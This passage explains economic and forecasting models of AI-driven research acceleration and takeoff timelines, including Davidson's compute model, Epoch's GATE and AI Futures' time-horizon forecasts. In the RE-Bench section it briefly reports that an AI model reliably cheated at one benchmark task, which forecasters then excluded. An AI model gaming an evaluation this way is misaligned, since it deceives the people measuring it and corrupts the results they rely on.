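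The exception is a scale with a maximum. If a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity, its success rate only reaches 100 percent, which is physically possible. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system could still lack abilities the tests leave out.

### How far one input can replace another

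AI research uses labour, compute for experiments and many kinds of work. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), to describe how easily inputs can replace one another. Suppose that compute and labour matter equally for a company's research effort, that both start at 1, and that AI multiplies the labour while compute stays the same. The table shows the resulting research effort.

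| Labour | Perfect substitutes | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 0.5 | Strict bottleneck (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 2 | 1 |

With *perfect substitutes*, research effort is the average of compute and labour, so enough labour makes up for any lack of compute. The *Cobb-Douglas* form raises each input to a power and multiplies the results, which here gives the square root of the product of compute and labour. If compute is fixed, more labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. With a *strict bottleneck*, the scarcer input alone determines research effort, just as spare steering wheels don't increase the number of working cars.

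The gain from unlimited labour is finite only when σ is below 1, meaning that the inputs are *complements*. Even then, the gain can be very large. In this example, its ceiling is 512 at σ = 0.9, compared with 2 at σ = 0.5.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for partial automation. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, AI can do a fraction f of it, and people have to do the rest. If AI does its part instantly, the project takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so the greatest possible speed-up is

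1/(1 − f).

Automating half of the work (f = 0.5) doubles the speed, automating 90 percent (f = 0.9) multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 percent (f = 0.99) multiplies it by 100. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore makes the work ten times faster again. A forecaster who uses this rule will expect modest effects for a long time and then a steep rise, and will care a great deal about the last few tasks.

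The rule assumes a strict bottleneck between tasks. Tadepalli's model contains a more general ceiling, (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)), which reduces to 1/(1 − f) when σ is 0.

| Share automated | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 |

The ceilings are higher at σ = 0.5 because a company can partly make up for a shortage of human work by doing more of everything else. The choice of σ also affects Tadepalli's results. The capability return of 3.45 assumes σ = 0.61, the value in *GATE*. At σ = 0, with everything else unchanged, it would be about 1.35.

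### Are compute and researchers substitutes?

For AI research, much of the dispute is about experiments. Millions of AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. But they might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive software progress, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that compute is fixed. If compute and labour are substitutes, with σ above 1, the condition is λ > β, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed β. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give acceleration in the standard model, but with a labour weight of one half, the product is 0.3, which is less than β, so progress slows.

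If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off explosive growth without AI. But their condition describes the long run, and the ceiling of 512 suggests that research could speed up a great deal before compute limited it.

They then try to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, a company should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. The companies did so, and the resulting estimate is 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

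But the experiments also got bigger. If researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, the relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can afford, and the cost of each rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean a strict bottleneck. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what the modeller counts as an input.

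Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of that fraction does not matter if it stayed constant, but it may not have. The assumption is a particular problem for the lower estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which probably helps explain why the fit looks so good. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of these problems, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

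### Weak links in the wider economy

Growth economists usually assume that tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They set σ at 0.3 for the whole economy and start with an extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some of the work. If that work accounts for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

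(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5 infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 20 percent with σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent with σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.75 GDP would more than triple, and with σ = 1 it would become infinite. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it assumes that people whose work AI takes over do not move into the remaining jobs. If they did, the gain would be larger.

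Their full model allows workers to move and lets automation speed up the research that leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its earlier trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. Growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of research, where computers can invert matrices extremely quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay the benefits, because damage to one link can cause great harm.

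Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. The pace of automation is also in dispute. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, reports that Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, based on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

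It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI companies. The values of σ in models of AI-driven growth, typically between 0.5 and 0.67, draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. An AI company may have fewer tasks that only people can do than the wider economy, which includes kindergarten teachers and electricians. But its supply of chips may be a severe bottleneck.

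### What stays constant and what comes from outside

A constant feedback exponent means that the loop is as strong after a thousandfold improvement as it was at the start. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to come in "growth spurts". Suppose that training a system involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, the gains may be large enough to accelerate progress. But even if that process came to need no compute, the other would still need its half, so overall efficiency could only double, as the 1/(1 − f) rule gives for f = 0.5. A modeller who measured the exponent during the spurt and held it constant would wrongly predict an explosion.

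Modellers who use effective compute also tend to assume that better algorithms are equally useful at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Hans Gundlach and others, who found that the efficiency of initial training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They also consider an extreme case, in which capability equals compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

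If AI development works anything like this, automated research on a fixed stock of chips would stall early. But another possible explanation is that researchers found algorithms that suit large models because they knew more compute was coming. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

Compute and staff are usually exogenous inputs. Tadepalli holds both fixed, as do Whitfill and Wu, because they study short periods and because self-sustaining acceleration, by definition, excludes outside help. For a forecast, modellers instead assume a growth path, which can determine much of the answer. For example, if AI does all the research, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, software progress slows if compute is fixed. If compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at twice that rate, for as long as the modeller assumes compute keeps growing.

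If a model treats the path of compute as exogenous, that path cannot respond to anything that happens in the model. If AI improves faster than expected, the extra revenue buys no extra chips, though Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI companies already use such revenue to fund compute. Public opposition doesn't change the path either, although local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Many of the models also describe a single developer, so they cannot show a company spending more because a rival has.

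Modellers can make compute respond to AI progress, but this adds parameters. Cunningham and colleagues need five more elasticities to add economic feedback to their model. One is how much GDP rises when AI becomes more capable, and they found little direct evidence on it.

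## How do models built on compute and economic growth arrive at a date?

Modellers can avoid assuming a fixed path for compute by modelling the economy that pays for it. Tom Davidson did this in his 2023 Full Takeoff Model, and Epoch AI did it in GATE in 2025. To get a date from either model, the modeller estimates how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do every task, then calculates when the largest training run will reach that size.

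### How much compute would it take?

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, focuses less on the date than on *takeoff speed*, the time it takes to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so a plumber's choice of which pipe to replace counts, but the physical work of replacing it doesn't. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. In his sense, AI could automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year and there were enough compute to replace everyone who does the task, even if organisations don't actually make the change.

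His best guess is that training AI to do all of these tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.) The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Davidson adapted his range of training requirements from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which starts from the human brain. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses 10^15 FLOP per second as a standard estimate of the brain's computation. A chip with a tenth of that capacity rented for about $1 an hour, so matching a brain would have cost around $10 an hour. Training takes much more compute than running the AI. A machine-learning system may need an enormous number of examples, and for some skills it may have to work on each one for a long time. Increasing the time per example from ten seconds to a month multiplies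 the compute by more than 100,000.

The brain is therefore only a loose anchor. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, so 10^36 FLOP is a trillion times what a person uses to grow up and learn a profession. At the other extreme, Davidson gives a 4 percent chance that training would take more compute than evolution did.

The model also needs an estimate of how much less compute would be enough for 20 percent of tasks. Davidson calls the difference the *effective FLOP gap*. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

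He has two main kinds of evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Studies of people suggest that a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. He extrapolates, "heroically" as he puts it, that a brain ten times as large would be worth about 120 points, which suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. But AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, which would make the gap wider than brain sizes suggest.

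### How fast do training runs grow?

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

software efficiency × FLOP per dollar of hardware × dollars spent on the run.

In the model, investment speeds up once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, because Davidson expects investors and other decision-makers to "wake up" to its value around then. After that, worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. He based this guess on the chip industry's recent growth, how long factories take to build, and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.

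For hardware and software he fitted equations like Jones's to past research. Each doubling of all the money ever spent on hardware research has doubled the performance of chips per dollar about five times. Spending on this research grows by 17 percent a year after the wake-up, but the running total includes decades of earlier spending and takes years to reach the same growth rate. FLOP per dollar therefore doubles every three years at first and more quickly later. For software, each doubling of total research spending gives only 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and the doubling time is about 2.2 years. (The 1.25 is the ratio λ/β, so Davidson's estimate is just above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.)

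Together these trends multiply the size of the largest run by about 2.5 every year. Growth is faster at first, about fivefold a year, because companies can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. Davidson gets an average of half an order of magnitude a year over the whole gap, so crossing its four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

### What automation adds

Takeoff would take eight years if companies used their AI only for demonstrations. In the full model, AI also helps build its successors. At each time step, the model calculates the size of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. AI then takes over that share of the work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. As a result, software and chips improve faster, the economy has more to spend on training, and the next run is larger than it would otherwise have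 been.

The size of the boost depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. In Davidson's model, automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − f) and, with his preferred value for substitution, by at most the cube of that. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64, depending on how many AI workers companies run. Physical equipment also limits the boost. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise the world's output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

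| Version of the model | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no automation | 8 |
| Full model, no automation | 12 |
| Full model with automation | 5 |
| Median of the Monte Carlo runs | 3 |

Takeoff without automation is slower in the full model because it includes bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out. With his best guesses for every parameter, the model gives 2044 as the year when AI could do all cognitive tasks.

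In Davidson's 10,000 Monte Carlo runs, the median date was 2043. The date came before 2030 in a tenth of the runs and had not come by 2100 in at least another tenth. Among the runs with a date this century, the middle 80 percent had takeoffs lasting between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Takeoff usually took less than five years, partly because Davidson discarded any draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. Discarding those draws left fewer wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

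Progress in the model can be both continuous and fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

Bio Anchors gave a median of 2053 with the same training requirements. Davidson's date is ten years earlier, mainly because AI in his model speeds up research and economic growth before it can do everything. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP in any case, a wider gap between that figure and the compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks makes takeoff slower but brings full automation forward, because AI starts helping sooner.

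The compute requirement, which is estimated from the brain, has more influence on takeoff speed than any other parameter, and it also strongly affects the date. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. That change of five orders of magnitude is small compared with the gap between estimates based on a human lifetime and those based on evolution. The date therefore depends largely on a number that nobody can measure. It also depends partly on trends that people can check, and compute and software have since improved faster than Davidson assumed.

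### Letting a planner choose the investment

Davidson calls his rules for how investment grows before and after the wake-up "hacky". GATE replaces them with the planner described earlier. GATE has three modules, and the output of each feeds the next.

The *compute module* turns money into effective compute. The planner can invest in chips and data centres, in hardware research or in software research. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware only affects chips bought from then on. About 30 percent of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Both kinds of research follow Jones's equation, with an extra term that slows progress as efficiency approaches a physical or mathematical ceiling. The module also limits total computing, because the Earth can only get rid of so much of the heat that computers give off.

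The *automation module* turns effective compute into automated tasks. Some of the compute goes to training, and the rest runs "digital workers", which need more compute for harder tasks. Below a certain threshold, a larger training run automates nothing new. Above it, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all. If automation started at 10^32 FLOP and finished at 10^36, for example, a run of 10^34 would automate half of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. *GATE* also allows extra computation per task to make up for a smaller training run. In one example, 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as a training run ten times as large.

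The *production module* turns the work of people and AI into economic output. On automated tasks, digital workers add to the human ones. The tasks are complements, so those that only people can do limit how much the others add to output. People whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones, unless the user switches this off. Output also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, which the planner can invest in. Part of the output then goes back into the compute module.

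The input to research in GATE is money, whereas in Davidson's model it includes research done by AI. AI can therefore speed up research in GATE only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, accept that this rules out a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense. For software to become many times more efficient within a year, the whole economy would have to grow at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 percent.

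People around the world earn about $50 trillion a year from their work, and AI that could do all of it would produce roughly that much every year. The planner cares about future as well as present consumption, so bringing full automation forward even slightly is worth an enormous sum. It therefore starts spending long before AI earns much.

*Adjustment costs* stop the planner from buying all the chips at once. A chip factory takes around two years to build, and its suppliers can't expand overnight either, so compute costs more when the world tries to add a lot of it quickly. Let x be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. What would normally cost one dollar then costs

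((1 + ax)^χ − 1)/(χax) dollars,

where a and χ (chi) are constants that set how steeply the cost rises. Suppose a is 1 year and χ is 3. Adding 10 percent to the stock then costs about 10 percent more than the normal price. Doubling the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price, and quadrupling it costs seven times.

### What the default run shows

Even with these costs, the planner invests far more in AI than the real economy does. Epoch AI's March 2025 announcement of *GATE* reports that the default run immediately puts about 20 percent of world output into AI. Potlogea and Ho give 24 percent, or $25 trillion in 2025. The announcement implies that actual spending on compute was about 0.2 percent of world output.

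In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, compared with about 3 percent a year in recent history. Potlogea and Ho, who helped to build the model, consider this "extremely unlikely". They were surprised by how little automation such fast growth takes in the model, where growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, which they call explosive, requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

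The announcement claims only that the world could gather enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks, even if research yields modest gains. AI Futures took a much earlier date, 2034, from the model.

They also tested three additions that make the model's projections more conservative: investors capture only part of the benefit of research, investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work. With all three included, the economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI does 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

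### Halving the investment in compute

To see how the loops work, suppose the planner was about to add 100 units of compute to a stock of 100 this year, and an unexpected government limit halves spending on new chips. With the constants used above, new compute falls by only about 35 percent, to 65 units, because the last chips would have been the most expensive. The stock also loses 30 units to wear, so it ends the year at 135 units instead of 170, about 21 percent lower.

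Research has its own budget, so software and hardware efficiency don't change at first, and effective compute also falls by 21 percent. This means fewer digital workers and a smaller largest training run. Automation falls only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of training compute. If the last task to be automated requires four orders of magnitude more training compute than the first, a run that is 21 percent smaller automates at most 2.5 percentage points fewer tasks. Output falls by much less than 21 percent, because the tasks that only people can do were already limiting it.

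The reinforcing loop then carries the shock into later years. Lower output leaves less to invest in chips and research, and the price of effective compute falls more slowly. But the planner also counteracts the shock. It puts the money it could not spend on chips into research, ordinary capital or consumption, and once the limit ends, it has a reason to buy more compute because scarcity has made compute more valuable. Catching up is expensive, though, because adjustment costs rise with the size of a purchase relative to the stock. Adding 170 units to a stock of 170 costs 2.3 times the normal price, but adding them to a stock of 135 costs 2.8 times.

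If the planner had known about the limit, it would have bought more chips before the limit began. The planner in GATE's basic version has this foresight, so a user who wants to study a surprise has to build it in separately. In Davidson's model, investment follows fixed rules, and no one stocks up beforehand. When used to compare policies, these models are therefore likely to give different estimates of the effect of a limit on compute, even if they make the same assumptions about the technology.

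### What the models leave out

Davidson explains that his model can estimate when AI could do 30 percent of research or when the economy will grow by 30 percent a year. It cannot predict when AI will become aware of its own situation, surpass people at deception or be able to kill everyone. These may happen at around the same time as something the model tracks, but its equations don't connect them.

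Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying broad patterns and calls its numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". It also warns that the computer sometimes fails to find the best plan. A user who gets a strange result can change the settings slightly to see whether it disappears. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists fitting the model to real-world data as remaining work.

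Both models leave out training data. *GATE* warns that this could make its dates too early, especially for tasks where AI has to learn from physical experience. Davidson thinks the omission could make his dates too early or too late, depending on how quickly companies can produce more data. He also leaves out the delay between developing an AI system and using it. He expects this delay to be short in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no distrustful customers.

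A harder objection to Davidson's result is that computers took decades to get from beginner to champion level at chess and Go, so they may not cross the human range in most paid work within ten years. Davidson replies that investment in game-playing programs grew more slowly and that the programs did not help to build their successors. He also suggests that the gap between ordinary professionals and the best is much narrower than the gap between amateurs and the best. These answers are reasonable, but he still considers the question very important to investigate further. The opposite objection is that progress might come in a sudden jump. Davidson puts the chance of a large jump near the human level at about 6 percent, and in his final estimate he makes a takeoff of less than a year more likely than it is in the model. His median remains three years, with a 10 percent chance of more than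 twenty.

The main objection to GATE is that nobody invests anything like $25 trillion a year in AI. Potlogea and Ho tested whether the gap arises because AI companies capture only part of the value they create, but adding this to the model barely changed its initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowered that investment to about 15 percent of world output, still some 75 times the actual level. They suggest other explanations, including fear of regulation or taxes and the cost of automating physical work, and admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even so, they count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

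That seems generous to the model. A planner who knows that full automation is coming will spend heavily to reach it, so the result mostly shows what follows from that assumption. Real investors don't know this, and the sceptics dispute it. The additions for uncertainty help only a little, because even the cautious planner gives full automation a 50 percent chance.

Potlogea and Ho find it somewhat reassuring that GATE's critics disagree about the direction of its errors. Some economists think the model ignores too many obstacles, while some AI researchers think it is too conservative because it leaves out software that improves itself and AI's effect on other technologies. But these errors cancel only if they are about the same size, and nobody has measured them. Potlogea and Ho could add obstacles until the output looked realistic, but they worry that this would force the model to produce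 the answer they wanted. Without some such correction, GATE's early growth depends on spending far above any level the real economy has reached.

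## How do models built on the length of tasks AI can do arrive at a date?

Davidson's model and GATE need an estimate of the compute it would take to automate all work, which nobody can measure. The AI Futures Project starts instead from the trend in the time horizon, which METR measures. In April 2025 it used this trend in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027. It published a more detailed model that December. Two months later, Thomas Kwa of METR reduced that model to two equations and removed the time horizon.

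### Extending the trend

METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for an AI model's chance of success at each task length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that these horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80 percent horizons were about one-fifth as long but grew in much the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

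In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended the trend to the superhuman coder, which they define as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 such coders per human engineer on 5 percent of its compute.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and estimated what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought it should be able to handle projects that take the best engineers about six months. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it times are not all top experts, so he guessed that six months of real work corresponds to about ten years on METR's scale. His 80 percent range runs from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half.

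At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes a little over 16 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, between the long-run trend and the faster pace since 2024. At that rate, AI would meet Lifland's ten-year requirement in 73 months, in the spring of 2031. Meeting Jurkovic's requirement would take ten doublings, or 45 months.

They also allowed for the doublings to get faster. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, which would cut his 73 months to 37. With that speedup, the time horizon would become infinite after 45 months.

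AI's time horizon could plausibly become infinite. AI Futures' *Beyond the last horizon* points out that human skill doesn't seem to depend much on task length: a good coder can write both short and long programs, while a poor coder can write neither. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some point. This is a decent argument about where the trend ends up, but it is little help in predicting when the trend will start to bend.

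The method then adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than those they have released. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research along the way. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which lists what an AI might still lack once it does well on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because an AI could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

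The median person scored 0.66 on these tasks after eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, counting only the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. The logistic curve they fitted to the record scores reaches 1.5 in 2026.

An AI with that score could still be far from replacing a company's engineers, because RE-Bench tasks are short, need little background knowledge and are scored automatically. The forecasters therefore estimated how many months it would take to close each remaining gap at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

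| Remaining gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

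The last column comes from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that they roughly agreed with AI Futures about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, so the two groups differ mainly over the gaps. Their largest disagreement is about feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts, but most real projects have no running score.

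These estimates are mostly informed guesses. To estimate the effect of missing feedback, Jurkovic looked at how much worse AI does on METR's messier tasks. On messy tasks under an hour long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as a version of GPT-4 had done on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. He then reduced his estimate to three months, partly because an AI that can handle very long projects should have learned to cope with some missing feedback.

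The months in the table have to be converted to calendar months, because AI speeds up research as it improves. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. In the method, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, so overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast. The speed-up builds gradually. If the multiplier on algorithmic progress starts at 1.1, it reaches only 1.87 halfway through under the intended formula, although a coding error gave a higher figure in the original runs. Under the intended formula, Lifland's 42.5 months would take about 28 calendar months.

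| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All three overall judgements are later than the dates the methods produce. The ranges are also wide. For example, Lifland's 80 percent range for the second method runs from 2025 to beyond 2050.

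### From a time horizon to a compute requirement

If investment in chips slows, the length of tasks AI can do will probably grow more slowly too. The December 2025 model accounts for this by measuring growth against effective compute instead of calendar time. AI Futures divides the path the model describes into three stages, though the same equations apply to all of them. AI first takes over coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers.

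The modellers first estimate how much effective compute the leading AI project had when each past AI model came out. They compare these estimates with METR's time horizons to see how the horizon grew with effective compute. They then extend that relationship to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, which gives the effective compute required to reach it.

Suppose effective compute has grown tenfold a year while the horizon doubled every six months. Each tenfold increase then brings two doublings. Going from two hours to 2,000 hours, a year's work, takes about ten doublings and therefore 100,000 times as much effective compute. At the old pace that takes five years. If effective compute grows tenfold only every two years, it takes ten, and if AI research assistants help it grow tenfold every six months, it takes two and a half. A calendar extrapolation would give five years in all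 three cases. (If each doubling needs 10 percent less progress than the last, counted in factors of ten, the requirement falls to about 1,800 times.)

The model uses the time horizon only to set this requirement, so someone who distrusts that measure could substitute an estimate based on the brain, like Davidson's, without changing the other equations.

### Why more coders are not enough

The automated coder is a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder. It has to match the productivity that the project's human coders would have without AI, using 5 percent of the project's compute. Before that point, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve. The modellers fix one end of the curve at the automated coder requirement and the other at their estimate of how much AI helps today. Lifland estimated that it helps as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers.

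In the model, coding speed rises with the square root of the number of coders, so having 1.8 times as many coders has the same effect as making the original team 1.34 times as fast. Coding tasks are also poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about a third, so at 90 percent automation AI could multiply coding labour by at most 32.

Coders then need chips to run their experiments. The company splits its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. The number of experiments it can complete depends on coding speed and experiment compute, which are slight complements, with an elasticity of 0.87. If the two have equal weight, a hundred times as many coders would produce only 2.9 times as many experiments, and unlimited coders about 88 times as many. AI Futures is very unsure about this ceiling. Its 90 percent range for how much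 unlimited coding labour could speed up research runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

### Research taste

*Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company with better taste gets more progress from each experiment, so taste can make up for a shortage of chips in a way that extra coding can't. If T is taste, X the number of experiments completed and S software efficiency, the model's central equation is

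dS/dt = T × X × S^(1−β).

This is Jones's equation with research effort split into two parts. More efficient software raises effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is.

The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, at 3.7. Each additional standard deviation therefore yields about 50 percent more progress per experiment. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

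AI first takes over decisions from the researchers with the worst taste, which barely changes the company's average taste. The effect grows as AI overtakes more researchers. AI Futures calls an AI that matches the best human researcher a *superhuman AI researcher*. At that point, the company no longer needs human researchers.

There is little evidence for this scale. AI Futures asked 12 people about differences between researchers, and their answers roughly fit the scale within the human range. But the model also applies the scale to AI far beyond that range. For example, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have taste worth about 45 times as much as a typical researcher's, before the model's upper limits on taste reduce the figure. No human is close to that level, so there is nobody to check the figure against.

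### When taste alone speeds up progress

After full automation, better taste improves the software, and better software improves taste. AI Futures asks whether this loop would speed up if the company got no more chips and coding got no better. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. Since training compute is fixed, taste grows in proportion to S^m, and the central equation becomes

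dS/dt = k × S^(1+m−β).

This is the earlier equation for self-improving software with m in place of λ. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, which AI Futures calls a *taste-only singularity*. Each doubling of research speed then takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the previous one. Lifland's median estimates amount to m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the runs the doublings get faster instead.

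The 20 percent applies to each doubling of research speed, which at these values requires software to become about 16 times as efficient. Each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 5 percent longer than the one before. The feedback exponent is 0.93, so the median case is just below the threshold, and a modest change in either estimate would move it above.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that software progress would accelerate after full automation. They mainly look at how quickly developers have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance, while AI Futures tries to measure taste directly. Taste seems closer to what would drive that acceleration, but researchers have much better data on efficiency.

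Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because in the full model the company keeps adding chips. AI Futures also estimates the time from the automated coder to *superintelligence*, which it defines as AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and a typical professional. In Lifland's runs, that transition takes less than a year 26 percent of the time and less than three years 43 percent. He raises these figures to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

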